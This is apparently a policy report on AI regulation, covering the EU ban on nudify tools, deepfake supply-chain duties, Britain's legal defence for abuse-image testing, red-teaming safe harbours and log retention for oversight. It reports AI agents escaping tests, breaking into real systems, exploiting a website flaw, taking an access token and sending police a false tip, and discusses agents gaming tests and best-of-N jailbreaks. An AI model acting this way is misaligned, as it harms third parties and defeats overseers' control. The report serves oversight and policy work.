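The case also shows that regulators who rely on companies' self-assessments can miss the risks of a chatbot. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X has published three annual reports under the act, and none of them assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

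### What the EU now requires of developers

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act did not include the ban on nudify tools. The Council, which represents the member states, added it in March 2026, and the European Parliament added its own version, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The timing suggests that the Grok scandal was a major reason for the ban.

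The final text is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It bans intimate images, video and audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and child sexual abuse material. A nudify app breaks the ban because making such material is its purpose. A general tool like Grok breaks it if both of these are true:

- Users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it "without requiring significant technical modification".
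- It lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material. The regulation suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk.

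The regulation doesn't require a test before release, but a developer can hardly show that its safeguards work without running one. In practice, a frontier developer that sells an image tool in Europe has to test it, build in safeguards and monitor how people use it.

National authorities are the main enforcers of the ban, as Kitson (2026) notes in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. But the Commission's AI Office usually enforces it against frontier developers, because the office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, impose fines, and withdraw or recall a system from the market. A developer that took in $17 billion a quarter, as Anthropic recently did, could be fined up to about $4.8 billion.

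This is a gain in control, because a regulator has both a reason and the legal power to take a frontier company's product off the market. The gain is narrow, though, because the regulation expressly leaves developers free to build the capability and applies only when they offer a system to others or put it into service. It would not have covered the OpenAI agents that escaped in July, which were still in testing and were not making images. A withdrawal in Europe also wouldn't stop a company from running the same system elsewhere.

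Two provisions could weaken the AI Office's oversight of systems like Grok. When a very large platform contains an AI system, regulators are supposed to start from the platform's own risk assessment, which in X's case left Grok out. They also need the company's consent to use information from a Digital Services Act case to enforce the AI Act, or vice versa. So an inspector who found evidence of a more general safety problem while investigating X might not be able to pass it on.

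When negotiators reached a provisional deal in May, Euronews (2026) reported that companies would have to build "permanent safety blocks" into their core software. The final wording is softer and requires only what is reasonable for the particular system. How strict this is in practice will depend partly on guidelines, on which the Commission is consulting until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudify apps from spreading on their platforms. The ban is only days old, so there are no results yet.

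### The supply-chain proposal

The most ambitious design dates from 2024. Miotti and Wasil wrote their paper for ControlAI, a group that also campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI. They argue that punishing users can't work alone because billions of people could make a deepfake, while only a few companies supply the means. They would therefore place duties on everyone in the chain:

- **Creators** would commit a crime by making or spreading a deepfake, and victims could sue them.
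- **Model developers** would be liable for negligence unless they took reasonable steps to stop their models from making deepfakes, showed that users could not easily get round those steps, and guaranteed that their training data contained no illegal material.
- **Model providers**, the companies that give people access to models, would have to monitor users, detect attempts to make deepfakes and cut off offenders.
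- **Compute providers** would have the same duties as model providers, including checks on who their customers are, much as banks must check theirs.

They cite precedents for the duties on developers. Makers of satellite navigation chips must make them stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can use them to guide missiles. The organisation behind LAION-5B, a large image collection, withdrew it after researchers found child abuse images in it, though no law required this.

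In February 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Critch organised an open letter with similar aims, which Bengio and hundreds of others signed. It called for penalties for people who knowingly create or help to spread harmful deepfakes, and for a full ban on sexual deepfakes of children, including fictional ones. It also called for developers and distributors to prevent their products from making harmful deepfakes, and to be liable if their safeguards were too easy to get round. ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), a summary with the same title as the letter, makes much the same demands but does not list compute providers as a separate group.

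The EU has now adopted a good part of this. Its rule applies if intimate images are a foreseeable result of the tool, which avoids a loophole that Miotti and Wasil found in a 2023 British bill. That bill would have applied only to people who intended their tools to make such images, so a developer could have denied that intention even if nearly all its customers used the tool that way.

Customer checks by compute providers are the part that would do the most to control frontier systems and the least to stop deepfakes. A person can make a deepfake on a home computer, or on a chip rented for a few minutes, so a check strict enough to catch this would have to cover almost every customer. Training a frontier system takes tens of thousands of chips for weeks, and only a few customers rent that many. A government that knew who those customers were could find most large training runs that use rented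 chips. Legislators who want these checks should probably write them as a separate rule with a high threshold, since the evidence about deepfakes does little to justify them.

### How much carries over to misalignment

Supporters of developer duties hope a company that learns to test, restrict and withdraw an image tool will be better able to do the same with a dangerous agent. There are three reasons to doubt this.

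One objection is that the tools that make most deepfakes may have little to do with frontier systems. Miotti and Wasil describe DeepFaceLab, a program that anyone can download, and a forum that supplied models for making fake pornography of particular people. An early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion has only about a billion parameters and runs on a gaming computer. A rule aimed at such tools could fully succeed without affecting any frontier developer. The main evidence against this objection is the Grok case, in which a frontier developer's own chatbot produced the images. The objection is therefore strong against a ban on nudify apps but much weaker against a duty like the EU's, which also covers general tools.

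The second doubt is about the safeguards themselves. A filter that recognises a naked body can't recognise a plan to deceive someone. The methods in the EU's list differ a great deal in how useful they would be against a misaligned agent:

| Safeguard | How it works against deepfakes | Likely use against a misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning training data | The model sees fewer sexual images | Some: filtering can remove specific dangerous knowledge, but probably not a bad aim |
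| Training the model to refuse | The model turns down the user's request | Little: the agent may act badly when nobody has asked it to |
| Filtering prompts and outputs | Software blocks images that show nudity | Little: harmful commands can look ordinary |
| Detecting abuse | The provider looks for suspicious patterns of use | Moderate, if the same records cover what agents do |
| Acting on complaints | Victims report images | Moderate: outsiders could report an agent that attacks their systems |
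| Cutting off access | The provider closes an account or withdraws the tool | High, as long as the provider still controls the computers |

These ratings rest on argument, since nobody seems to have tested whether companies with better image safeguards also control their agents better. The safeguards that carry over best to controlling agents depend on the provider running the system and have little to do with images.

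Tests for deepfakes also carry over badly to misalignment. If a developer tries 3,000 prompts for intimate fakes and gets none, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate on similar prompts is below 0.1%. Even that rate may be too high. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of 2025, and if 1% of them tried once a month, a 0.1% failure rate would produce 835 images a month. Still, the test measures the right thing, because anyone can see whether a picture shows a naked person. A misaligned agent could pass 3,000 tests by recognising them as tests and behaving well until release, and adding more prompts of the same kind wouldn't solve that problem.

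Still, the habit of delaying a release until it passes a test could be valuable, whatever the test covers. A company that has never held back a product for safety reasons has no procedure for doing so and nobody whose job is to block a release.

A deepfake ban could still set alignment research back if compliance falls to the people who would otherwise study misalignment. There is very little evidence on whether this happens. Vergnolle cites internal documents, first reported by the Washington Post, according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Assigning one of them full time to nudity filters would take up at least a third of the team. But it is just as plausible that such a company would respond to the threat of a fine by hiring, because three people could not meet the duty. The new staff would probably be experts in content moderation, who can't easily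 switch to alignment research, but hiring them would at least leave the existing team free for other work.

Staffing data from one company, from before any developer duty applied to it, can't settle this question. Legislators could easily find out by requiring large developers to report how many people work on each kind of safety, before and after a rule takes effect.

### Open-weight models and the liability of their developers

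Miotti and Wasil want the law to expect providers to offer access only through an interface they can shut off, because nobody can monitor or withdraw a downloaded model. This would effectively ban open-weight release of any model that could make deepfakes.

The EU takes a milder approach. Under its regulation, what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the developer released the system, with open-source release given as an example. A developer who can't recall a model may therefore only have to fix the next version. Someone who publishes only the trained parameters might also argue that the ban doesn't apply, as with the Act's marking rules. The meaning of "significant technical modification" will matter too. People could switch off the safety filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion by changing a line or two of code, which doesn't seem significant. Retraining a model on thousands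 of pornographic images probably is. The guidelines or the courts will have to decide the many cases in between.

AlgorithmWatch (2026), which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, argued in April that developers who take reasonable precautions should not be liable when other people misuse or jailbreak their systems. It worried about unintended effects on open-source AI. A small developer can't monitor what strangers do with its model, and if it were liable for everything they did, the safe choice would be not to publish the model.

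Fewer open releases would clearly make frontier systems easier to control. They would help victims of deepfakes less, because existing models would stay in circulation. Suppose tools that run on providers' computers make 70% of intimate fakes, safeguards block 90% of those, and half of the blocked users switch to a model they can download. The number of fakes would fall by about 32% (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5). Stopping new open releases wouldn't change that figure much until the old models were so outdated that people no longer wanted them.

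Losing open-weight models would hurt outside researchers. Verma and colleagues needed open models to find that watermarks can weaken refusals, because they had to change how the software chose each word. The experiments on subliminal learning used some open models, and the researchers who studied filtered pretraining data released their models for others to study. A researcher with access only through a company's interface can ask a model questions but usually can't look inside it or retrain it freely, and the company can close the account. Without open-weight models, companies would largely decide who could do alignment research and on what.

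However, nearly all of this research uses language models, while deepfake bans concern pictures, video and sound. The EU's ban covers only such material, so an open model that produces only text should fall outside it. Drafters can therefore avoid most of the harm to alignment research by limiting the duty to systems that produce realistic images, video or voices. This becomes harder as developers combine text, pictures and sound in one model. Developers could still publish a version without the parts that generate images, but some might decide this isn't worth the trouble or the legal risk.

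For combined models, a law could let developers give the full parameters to approved researchers under a contract that forbids passing them on. Much of the research could then continue without developers releasing the models publicly, although a leak could not be undone. The researchers would also need permission to test whether the models can produce the banned material. The EU's ban leaves some room for such testing, and Britain has created a separate defence for it.

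## When a ban also outlaws testing for the harm

To find out whether a model can make an illegal image, a tester normally has to ask it for one. If the safeguards fail, the tester may have committed a crime by making the image. A ban can therefore stop honest developers and charities from checking what a model can do, while offenders who ignore the law can still find out.

The conflict is sharpest for child sexual abuse images. Testers can avoid it when the images are of adults, because the usual offence is making an intimate image without the person's consent. The Reuters reporters who tested Grok in February used photographs of themselves and their colleagues. A child can't give such consent, and in Britain the images are illegal even if the child is fictional.

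Researchers can check training data without looking at the images. A Stanford team found abuse images in LAION-5B largely by comparing digital fingerprints of its files with lists of known images, and a Canadian child protection centre confirmed matches. This doesn't work for a model's output, because a newly generated image isn't on any list. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, says in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that most companies have had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods". Nobody seems to have measured how many faults those methods miss.

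### How the British defence works

In November 2025 the Home Office told Parliament that the law either blocked companies from testing for child abuse images, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images or exposed them to serious legal risk if they did. Its *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* adds that developers couldn't tell when a safeguard had failed or whether a repair had worked.

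The Crime and Policing Bill already included a power to authorise tests for child abuse images, which the government replaced with a wider power on 12 November. Home Office minister Lord Hanson explained in *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), a letter to another peer, that the new power would also cover extreme pornography, intimate images of adults, and text such as advice on grooming children.

The bill became law in April as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State, a senior minister, make regulations that give authorised testers a defence, but it protects no one until those regulations are in force. The purpose of a test must be to find out whether a technology was made or adapted to produce prohibited material, or could be used to do so. The power therefore covers ordinary chatbots as well as tools built for abuse.

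The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), gives AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, as examples of possible testers. The minister could also authorise civil servants. AISI expects only "a small number of organisations" to qualify. The Act sets no criteria, so a university laboratory can't tell from the text whether it could qualify.

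For England and Wales, the Act lists 12 provisions to which the defence can apply, with similar lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland. The offences covered include making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating an intimate deepfake of an adult or asking someone else to create one. The Act also creates offences of possessing pornography that shows sex between relatives, or in which someone pretends to be under 16, but neither is on the list. Once those offences take effect, an authorised tester could commit one by accident and have no defence under the scheme. The minister can add offences to the list by regulation.

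Most of the safeguards are still to come. The regulations may attach conditions to each authorisation, let the minister suspend or withdraw it, set fees to cover costs, and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but individual authorisations don't need their approval. The government also promised a group of experts to help design rules that prevent leaks and protect sensitive data and the researchers' wellbeing.

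The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but the government does not appear to have made the regulations by early December. If it hasn't, nobody can yet rely on the defence, almost 13 months after the government announced it. The law firm DWF notes in *Crime and Policing Act* that many of the Act's provisions await further regulations or later start dates.

One of the provisions not yet in force in August was a new offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to produce child abuse images. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the testing defence could let approved organisations possess such tools to study them. If the offence took effect before the regulations, a charity examining such a tool would have to rely on a general defence for preventing or investigating crime, and prove it in court after being charged. An authorisation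 would establish before the test began that the charity was allowed to possess the tool.

AISI helped shape the law and is working with the Home Office to consult experts on the conditions for testing. It has also published a safety protocol with Thorn, a child safety organisation, for developers and the sites that host models. AISI accepts that checks before release can't fully prevent misuse, especially of open-weight models.

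### Permission or duty

Children's campaigners welcomed the defence but wanted the government to make testing compulsory. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, said in the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025) that "this cannot be optional". Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, called the measure "permission, not obligation", according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

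Kidron proposed requiring providers of online services, including generative AI, to assess the risk that people could use them to create child abuse images. Her first version, in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), carried penalties of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. Her second version, in March 2026, would have given providers two working days to report a risk and 14 days to reduce it.

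Hanson had argued that the duty would overburden the regulator and the police and duplicate the Online Safety Act. Another peer asked who would judge the companies' assessments and what would happen if they were superficial. The question was fair, since X's risk assessments had left out Grok. In March the government offered to bring more AI services under the Online Safety Act instead, but Kidron said officials had told her this would cover only chatbots. The final Act's provisions on image generators contain no duty to assess risk.

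A legal defence for testing helps developers who already want to test. It doesn't make a developer test if it would rather not know the results, and a company may have good commercial reasons not to create a record of its own model's failures. But even people who want to make direct tests compulsory need the defence first, because without it a duty to test would require companies to commit crimes.

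Mandatory testing looks unlikely for now. In January, when an MP asked about requiring tests for child abuse images, the AI minister said that "no option is off the table" (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models generally. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

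### The position in the United States

Most frontier developers are American, and a British defence can't protect tests they run in California. US federal law bans sexual images of real children and computer-made images that people can't tell apart from real ones. The law has a defence for someone who possesses fewer than three such images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, but the defence doesn't cover making them.

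Even as a defence to possession, it would not cover much testing, because more thorough testing makes the tester more likely to lose it. If a model's safeguards fail once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who ran 3,000 prompts would have a 58% chance of ending up with three or more illegal images, enough to lose the defence.

American law is more lenient about some wholly fictional images. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images at home, relying on a 1969 Supreme Court decision about private possession. The judge let charges of producing and distributing the images continue. Gullon-Scott contrasts the American approach with Britain's in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (2026). A right to possess such images at home would do little to protect a company that made them on its own servers.

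The United States does not appear to have an equivalent of the British defence. The closest proposal may be a 2025 Senate bill, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which would encourage developers to screen their training data for known abuse images and limit their liability when they do. That would help with datasets like LAION-5B, but it would not clearly protect someone who tests whether a finished model will generate new abuse images.

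### Copyright locks

Copyright law can create the same kind of conflict. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, even if they don't then copy anything illegally. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. One exemption protects researchers who look for security flaws in good faith.

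In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for a similar exemption to study generative AI for bias and other harmful outputs. They feared that the security exemption covered flaws that let hackers in but not flaws that made a model discriminate. The Justice Department supported protecting such research. The Librarian refused the exemption because the Register found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201. An exemption would not require a company to restore a researcher's closed account.

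The refusal may have hurt researchers less than it seems. Someone who words a prompt cleverly to get past a model's safeguards already has access to the model, so this probably doesn't legally count as breaking a lock. The legal risk is greater for someone who decrypts a model stored on a device to study its parameters.

The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027. President Trump dismissed both the Librarian of Congress and the Register of Copyrights in May 2025, and the Register sued to keep her post, so different officials may make the next decision. Three years is a long wait in this field, given that OpenAI's first reasoning model was only a month old when the Librarian refused the request.

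### Terms of service and the safe harbor proposal

AI companies' terms of service often forbid users from bypassing safeguards, reverse-engineering a model or collecting its outputs automatically. These rules help prevent misuse, but they also prohibit much of what outside safety testers do. A tester who breaks them can lose their account in the middle of a study or, though this is less likely, be sued.

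In March 2024, Longpre, who led the study of website restrictions, and other researchers proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. Companies would make a legal commitment not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules for disclosing what they find, and a technical commitment not to suspend their accounts for such testing. Universities or other independent bodies could vet the researchers so that companies couldn't pick only friendly ones, and anyone who lost an account could appeal.

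More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. After seeing an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its own protections to academic research on model safety, though the paper still describes their scope as unclear. This shows that outside pressure can change a company's policy, but not that researchers then found more faults.

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise, and the promise doesn't bind prosecutors or anyone else whose rights a test might affect. No company can give a researcher permission to make child abuse images. A complete solution for testing for that harm therefore needs both an exemption from the criminal law and protection from the company.

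### What a drafter should specify

The British Act answers some of the questions that a testing exemption raises and leaves the others to regulations.

| Question | What the law should specify | What the British Act specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Who may test? | Published criteria, open to independent testers as well as developers, and a deadline for decisions | A minister chooses |
| What may they do? | Every offence a test could involve, including keeping and sharing results | A list of offences, which a minister can change |
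| Where? | Secure computers, with rules for rented servers and tests that cross borders | Nothing yet |
| Whom do they tell? | Who must learn of a fault, and how soon | Nothing yet |
| What do they delete? | When testers destroy the material and what records they keep | Nothing yet |

Testing a model can trigger existing reporting duties. American online services must report apparent child abuse images to a national clearing house. If testers sent in every such image a model made during a test, investigators could waste time looking for children who don't exist. Lawmakers could require a separate report that describes the fault without including the image.

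Images that testers keep may leak, but if testers destroy everything, nobody can check the result or confirm that the model has been fixed. Testers could delete the images but keep the model's version number and the number of attempts and failures. They could also store the prompts securely, since a prompt that produces such images is itself dangerous.

An exemption can still fail to protect testers. If it lists too few offences, testers can still be prosecuted for the ones left out, as with the two new British pornography offences. Leaving the details to regulations makes them easier to update, which is why the Home Office does so, but testers have no protection until a minister makes the regulations. Drafters could avoid this gap by writing a basic interim defence into the Act, or by delaying any new offence until the testing rules are ready.

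Companies can also keep control of the testing. If a minister authorises only developers to test their own models, outsiders have to trust the developers' results. Even an authorised outsider still needs access to the model. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked American developers in 2026 not to give AISI new models before release. The administration dropped the request in October. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that AISI has since resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A testing defence would have made no difference to that dispute, because it protects testers from prosecution but doesn't give them access to models.

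### Whether these exemptions help people who test for misalignment

The British defence would do little directly for researchers who check whether a model lies to its users or resists being shut down. It covers only prohibited material, and their work usually breaks no criminal law. They are more likely to need early access to the model, permission to retrain it and an account that stays open.

Some tests for misalignment could involve crimes, such as tests of whether an agent will break into computers. Testers can run these lawfully on machines they own. But an exemption that also excused break-ins like those by OpenAI's agents in July would weaken the developer's reason to build a secure test setting. The law should protect testing inside a sealed system and leave the tester liable for anything an agent does outside it.

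Ministers probably couldn't extend the British defence that far. They can change the list of offences, but the Act defines testing as checking whether a technology can create prohibited material, and a break-in isn't material. The defence might extend to illegal text, such as some instructions for terrorists, though the Home Office justified the power to change the list as a way to keep up with changes in the law on prohibited images.

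An indirect benefit is more plausible. Tests for dangerous biological knowledge also need vetted staff, secure computers and rules about what to delete, so AISI could reuse what it learns from designing the conditions for abuse-image tests. This is an inference that can't be checked against experience until the first authorised tests take place.

The safe harbor proposal would help misalignment researchers more, because it protects good-faith safety research whatever fault the researcher is looking for. It would not let them inspect a model's internals or retrain it. A legislator drafting a defence for one harm could add some of that wider protection. For example, the law could require any developer that uses the defence to let an independent authorised tester repeat its tests, and bar the developer from closing the accounts of safety researchers who follow published rules.

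## Privacy rules, activity records and outside audits

Tests before release can't find every fault, so overseers also need to know what a system did once it was running. A useful record of an agent's work contains its instructions, the pages and files it read, its written reasoning, the commands it sent, the model version and the time of each step. Privacy rules encourage companies to delete this material because it may include a patient's test results or a bank's plans for a merger.

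### Why overseers need stored records

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains why a company will miss some attacks if it checks each request as it arrives and then discards it. In best-of-N jailbreaking, a person sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If each version has a 1% chance of working, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will work. The attempts are easy to recognise only when they are seen together.

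Misaligned behaviour can also unfold over many steps. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after being told to stop. A monitor that sees only the agent's latest command may find nothing wrong.

Stored records also let investigators look for faults that nobody had thought of when the records were made. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed some transcripts, and these revealed in August that a fourth break-in had happened in January. Because the company had kept its transcripts, it could then search 481 million of them, and it found no other case as serious.

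### How long companies keep records

| Rule or contract | What it covers | How long |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | At least six months |
| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | Personal data | No longer than the purpose requires |
| California's hiring rules | Data from automated hiring decisions | At least four years |
| Anthropic's default for its strongest models | Customers' prompts and Claude's outputs | At least 30 days |
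| Zero data retention | Business customers' prompts and outputs | Not kept by the developer after processing |

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and other laws can change it. The 2026 amendments postponed the duty to December 2027 for most of these systems. A general-purpose model isn't high-risk in itself, so a developer testing a coding agent doesn't normally have to keep its logs for six months. Developers of the most capable models must track and report serious incidents, but the Act doesn't set a retention period for the everyday records that might reveal them.

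Since October 2025, California's employment rules have required employers to keep records for four years. An employer may therefore have to keep data about a rejected job application much longer than a frontier developer must keep the transcript of an escaped AI agent.

The GDPR sets no fixed limit on how long a company may keep personal data. A company may keep it for safety monitoring if it can justify the purpose and the period, and people can ask for deletion, with some exceptions. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, hospitals and law firms could not use the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy rules, including the GDPR. That claim is too broad, since the GDPR doesn't forbid storing data for 30 days. But keeping data too long can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover,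 whichever is higher, while deleting a safety record early usually brings no penalty, so a cautious lawyer will recommend a short period.

Data-protection law can also improve control of AI systems. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. The regulator was concerned with privacy and children's access, but it had the power to interrupt a leading AI service before the AI Act became law.

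For business customers, contracts often matter more than the GDPR. Under zero data retention, the developer keeps neither the prompt nor the answer after processing a request. Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models in June 2026 and required 30 days of storage. According to Willing, companies including Microsoft restricted their use of the models. In August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero retention, and two weeks later Anthropic partly reversed its decision. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default, but eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero retention until a new system is ready.

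Within three months, competition for customers had reduced the records available to a developer, without any change in the law. A legal minimum for every frontier developer would remove this pressure, at least among the companies it covered.

### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

By contrast, the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI forced the company to keep more records. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. The newspaper wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles, and feared that evidence was being lost. On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

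The order covered ordinary ChatGPT users and many businesses that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, but not ChatGPT Enterprise customers or customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI objected that it had promised users their deleted chats would disappear, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September, after about four and a half months. In November the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

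The order greatly reduced privacy for people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and it brought almost no benefit for alignment research. OpenAI held the logs separately, and only a small legal and security team could use them, only to meet its legal obligations. A rule meant to help safety overseers would have to specify who may search the records and for what purpose. But the order shows that a frontier developer can store chats on this scale when a court requires it.

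### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

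Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The website marked Claude's false tip as spam, so it never reached homicide detectives. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it.

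Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police say Anthropic told them nine days later, on 7 October, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that a note in Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In another, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a tool on a university's website, so it found and exploited a flaw in the site's software to run commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic judged that the cases had little real-world impact and described most of them as "persistence",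 in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

The following table shows what investigators could have reconstructed if Anthropic had automatically deleted the transcript after a fixed period. This scenario is hypothetical, because the company still had the transcript in September, and its retention rules for customers don't apply to its own tests.

| Retention | Deletion date | What investigators could reconstruct |
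|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 17 August 2026 | Only what the police held: the wording, the time and the empty contact fields. The transcript would have been gone for 42 days when Anthropic found the tip |
| 90 days | 16 October 2026 | The whole episode, if Anthropic saved a copy within 18 days of finding it. The police would have had nine days to ask for one |
| 180 days | 14 January 2027 | The whole episode, with 99 days for the police or an outside auditor to ask for the transcript |

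With 30-day retention, Anthropic would probably never have learned of the tip, and the police would have had no reason to suspect an AI. From the transcript, Anthropic concluded that Claude seemed to be producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. Someone with only the text of the tip could not tell this from deliberate deception.

Even a 180-day retention period is sometimes too short. Anthropic didn't find the January break-in until August, at least 182 days later. Deletion rules should therefore exempt records of incidents under investigation, and the retention period should reflect how long companies take to find faults. Faster detection would also help. If Anthropic had searched every transcript for false statements to public bodies within a week, 30 days would have been enough.

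### Keeping records without exposing private data

Under Anthropic's 30-day retention policy, staff can't read stored conversations by default. If software flags one, a member of a small approved group can open it, and the system records each access in a log that reviewers can't alter. The company deletes conversations that aren't flagged after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them.

The new system goes further by letting customers store the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes software that searches a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse and sends any warning directly to the customer. More than 100 companies helped design it. In OpenAI's version, called Private Safety Processing, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI learns only its category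 and severity.

This arrangement works well for catching a thief who uses a bank's account to plan cyberattacks, because the bank wants to know. It works less well when an agent harms someone other than the customer using it. If a bank's agent had sent the false tip, the bank would hold the only transcript and might prefer not to tell the police. The developer might never learn enough to correct the model, which thousands of other customers also use.

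Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says that customers will need their own staff to handle the alerts. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that customers can apply their own retention policies, so they may delete records at different times. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals and incidents among the challenges for private monitoring systems.

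Legislators could require customers to keep these records for a minimum period and to give the developer the relevant part when an agent harms a third party. A court or regulator could settle disputes about what is relevant.

Keeping only flagged records would protect more people's privacy. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, a first scan selected 9.2 million for closer review. Keeping only those would discard 98% of the transcripts, but any relevant ones the scan missed would be lost for good. In Baker and colleagues' reward hacking experiment, a monitor given only a model's actions and answers missed 40% of the cheating.

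For example, Anthropic found the false tip almost three weeks after publishing the results of its large search on 9 September. Either the search did not include the transcript containing it, or the software and reviewers rated the tip less serious than a break-in.

A company could reduce this loss by also keeping a small random sample of unflagged records. If an agent made the same unnoticed mistake 200 times, a 1% sample would have an 87% chance of including at least one example. The company could also delete the text of conversations early but keep a list of the agent's actions for longer, with the time, account, model version, tools used and sites contacted. In the Philadelphia case, such a list would have shown which model submitted the form, though not why. If the list could identify a user, it would still be personal data, so the company would need to restrict access to it.

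Real-time monitoring can prevent some incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that detects when a model tries to escape a test, blocks the command and alerts a person. But the software can only block behaviour its designers anticipated.

### What New York City's bias audits achieved

Records are more useful if someone outside the company can check them. New York City requires outside audits to address a present harm, discrimination by hiring software. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

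The main calculation is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50, or 0.7. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the city's law requires employers only to publish the ratio, and they can keep using a tool with a low one.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement or outweigh it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, which the paper calls "null compliance".

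For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked on such audits or knew the field well. They concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing system, partly because its definitions were unclear and auditors had trouble getting data from employers and software vendors.

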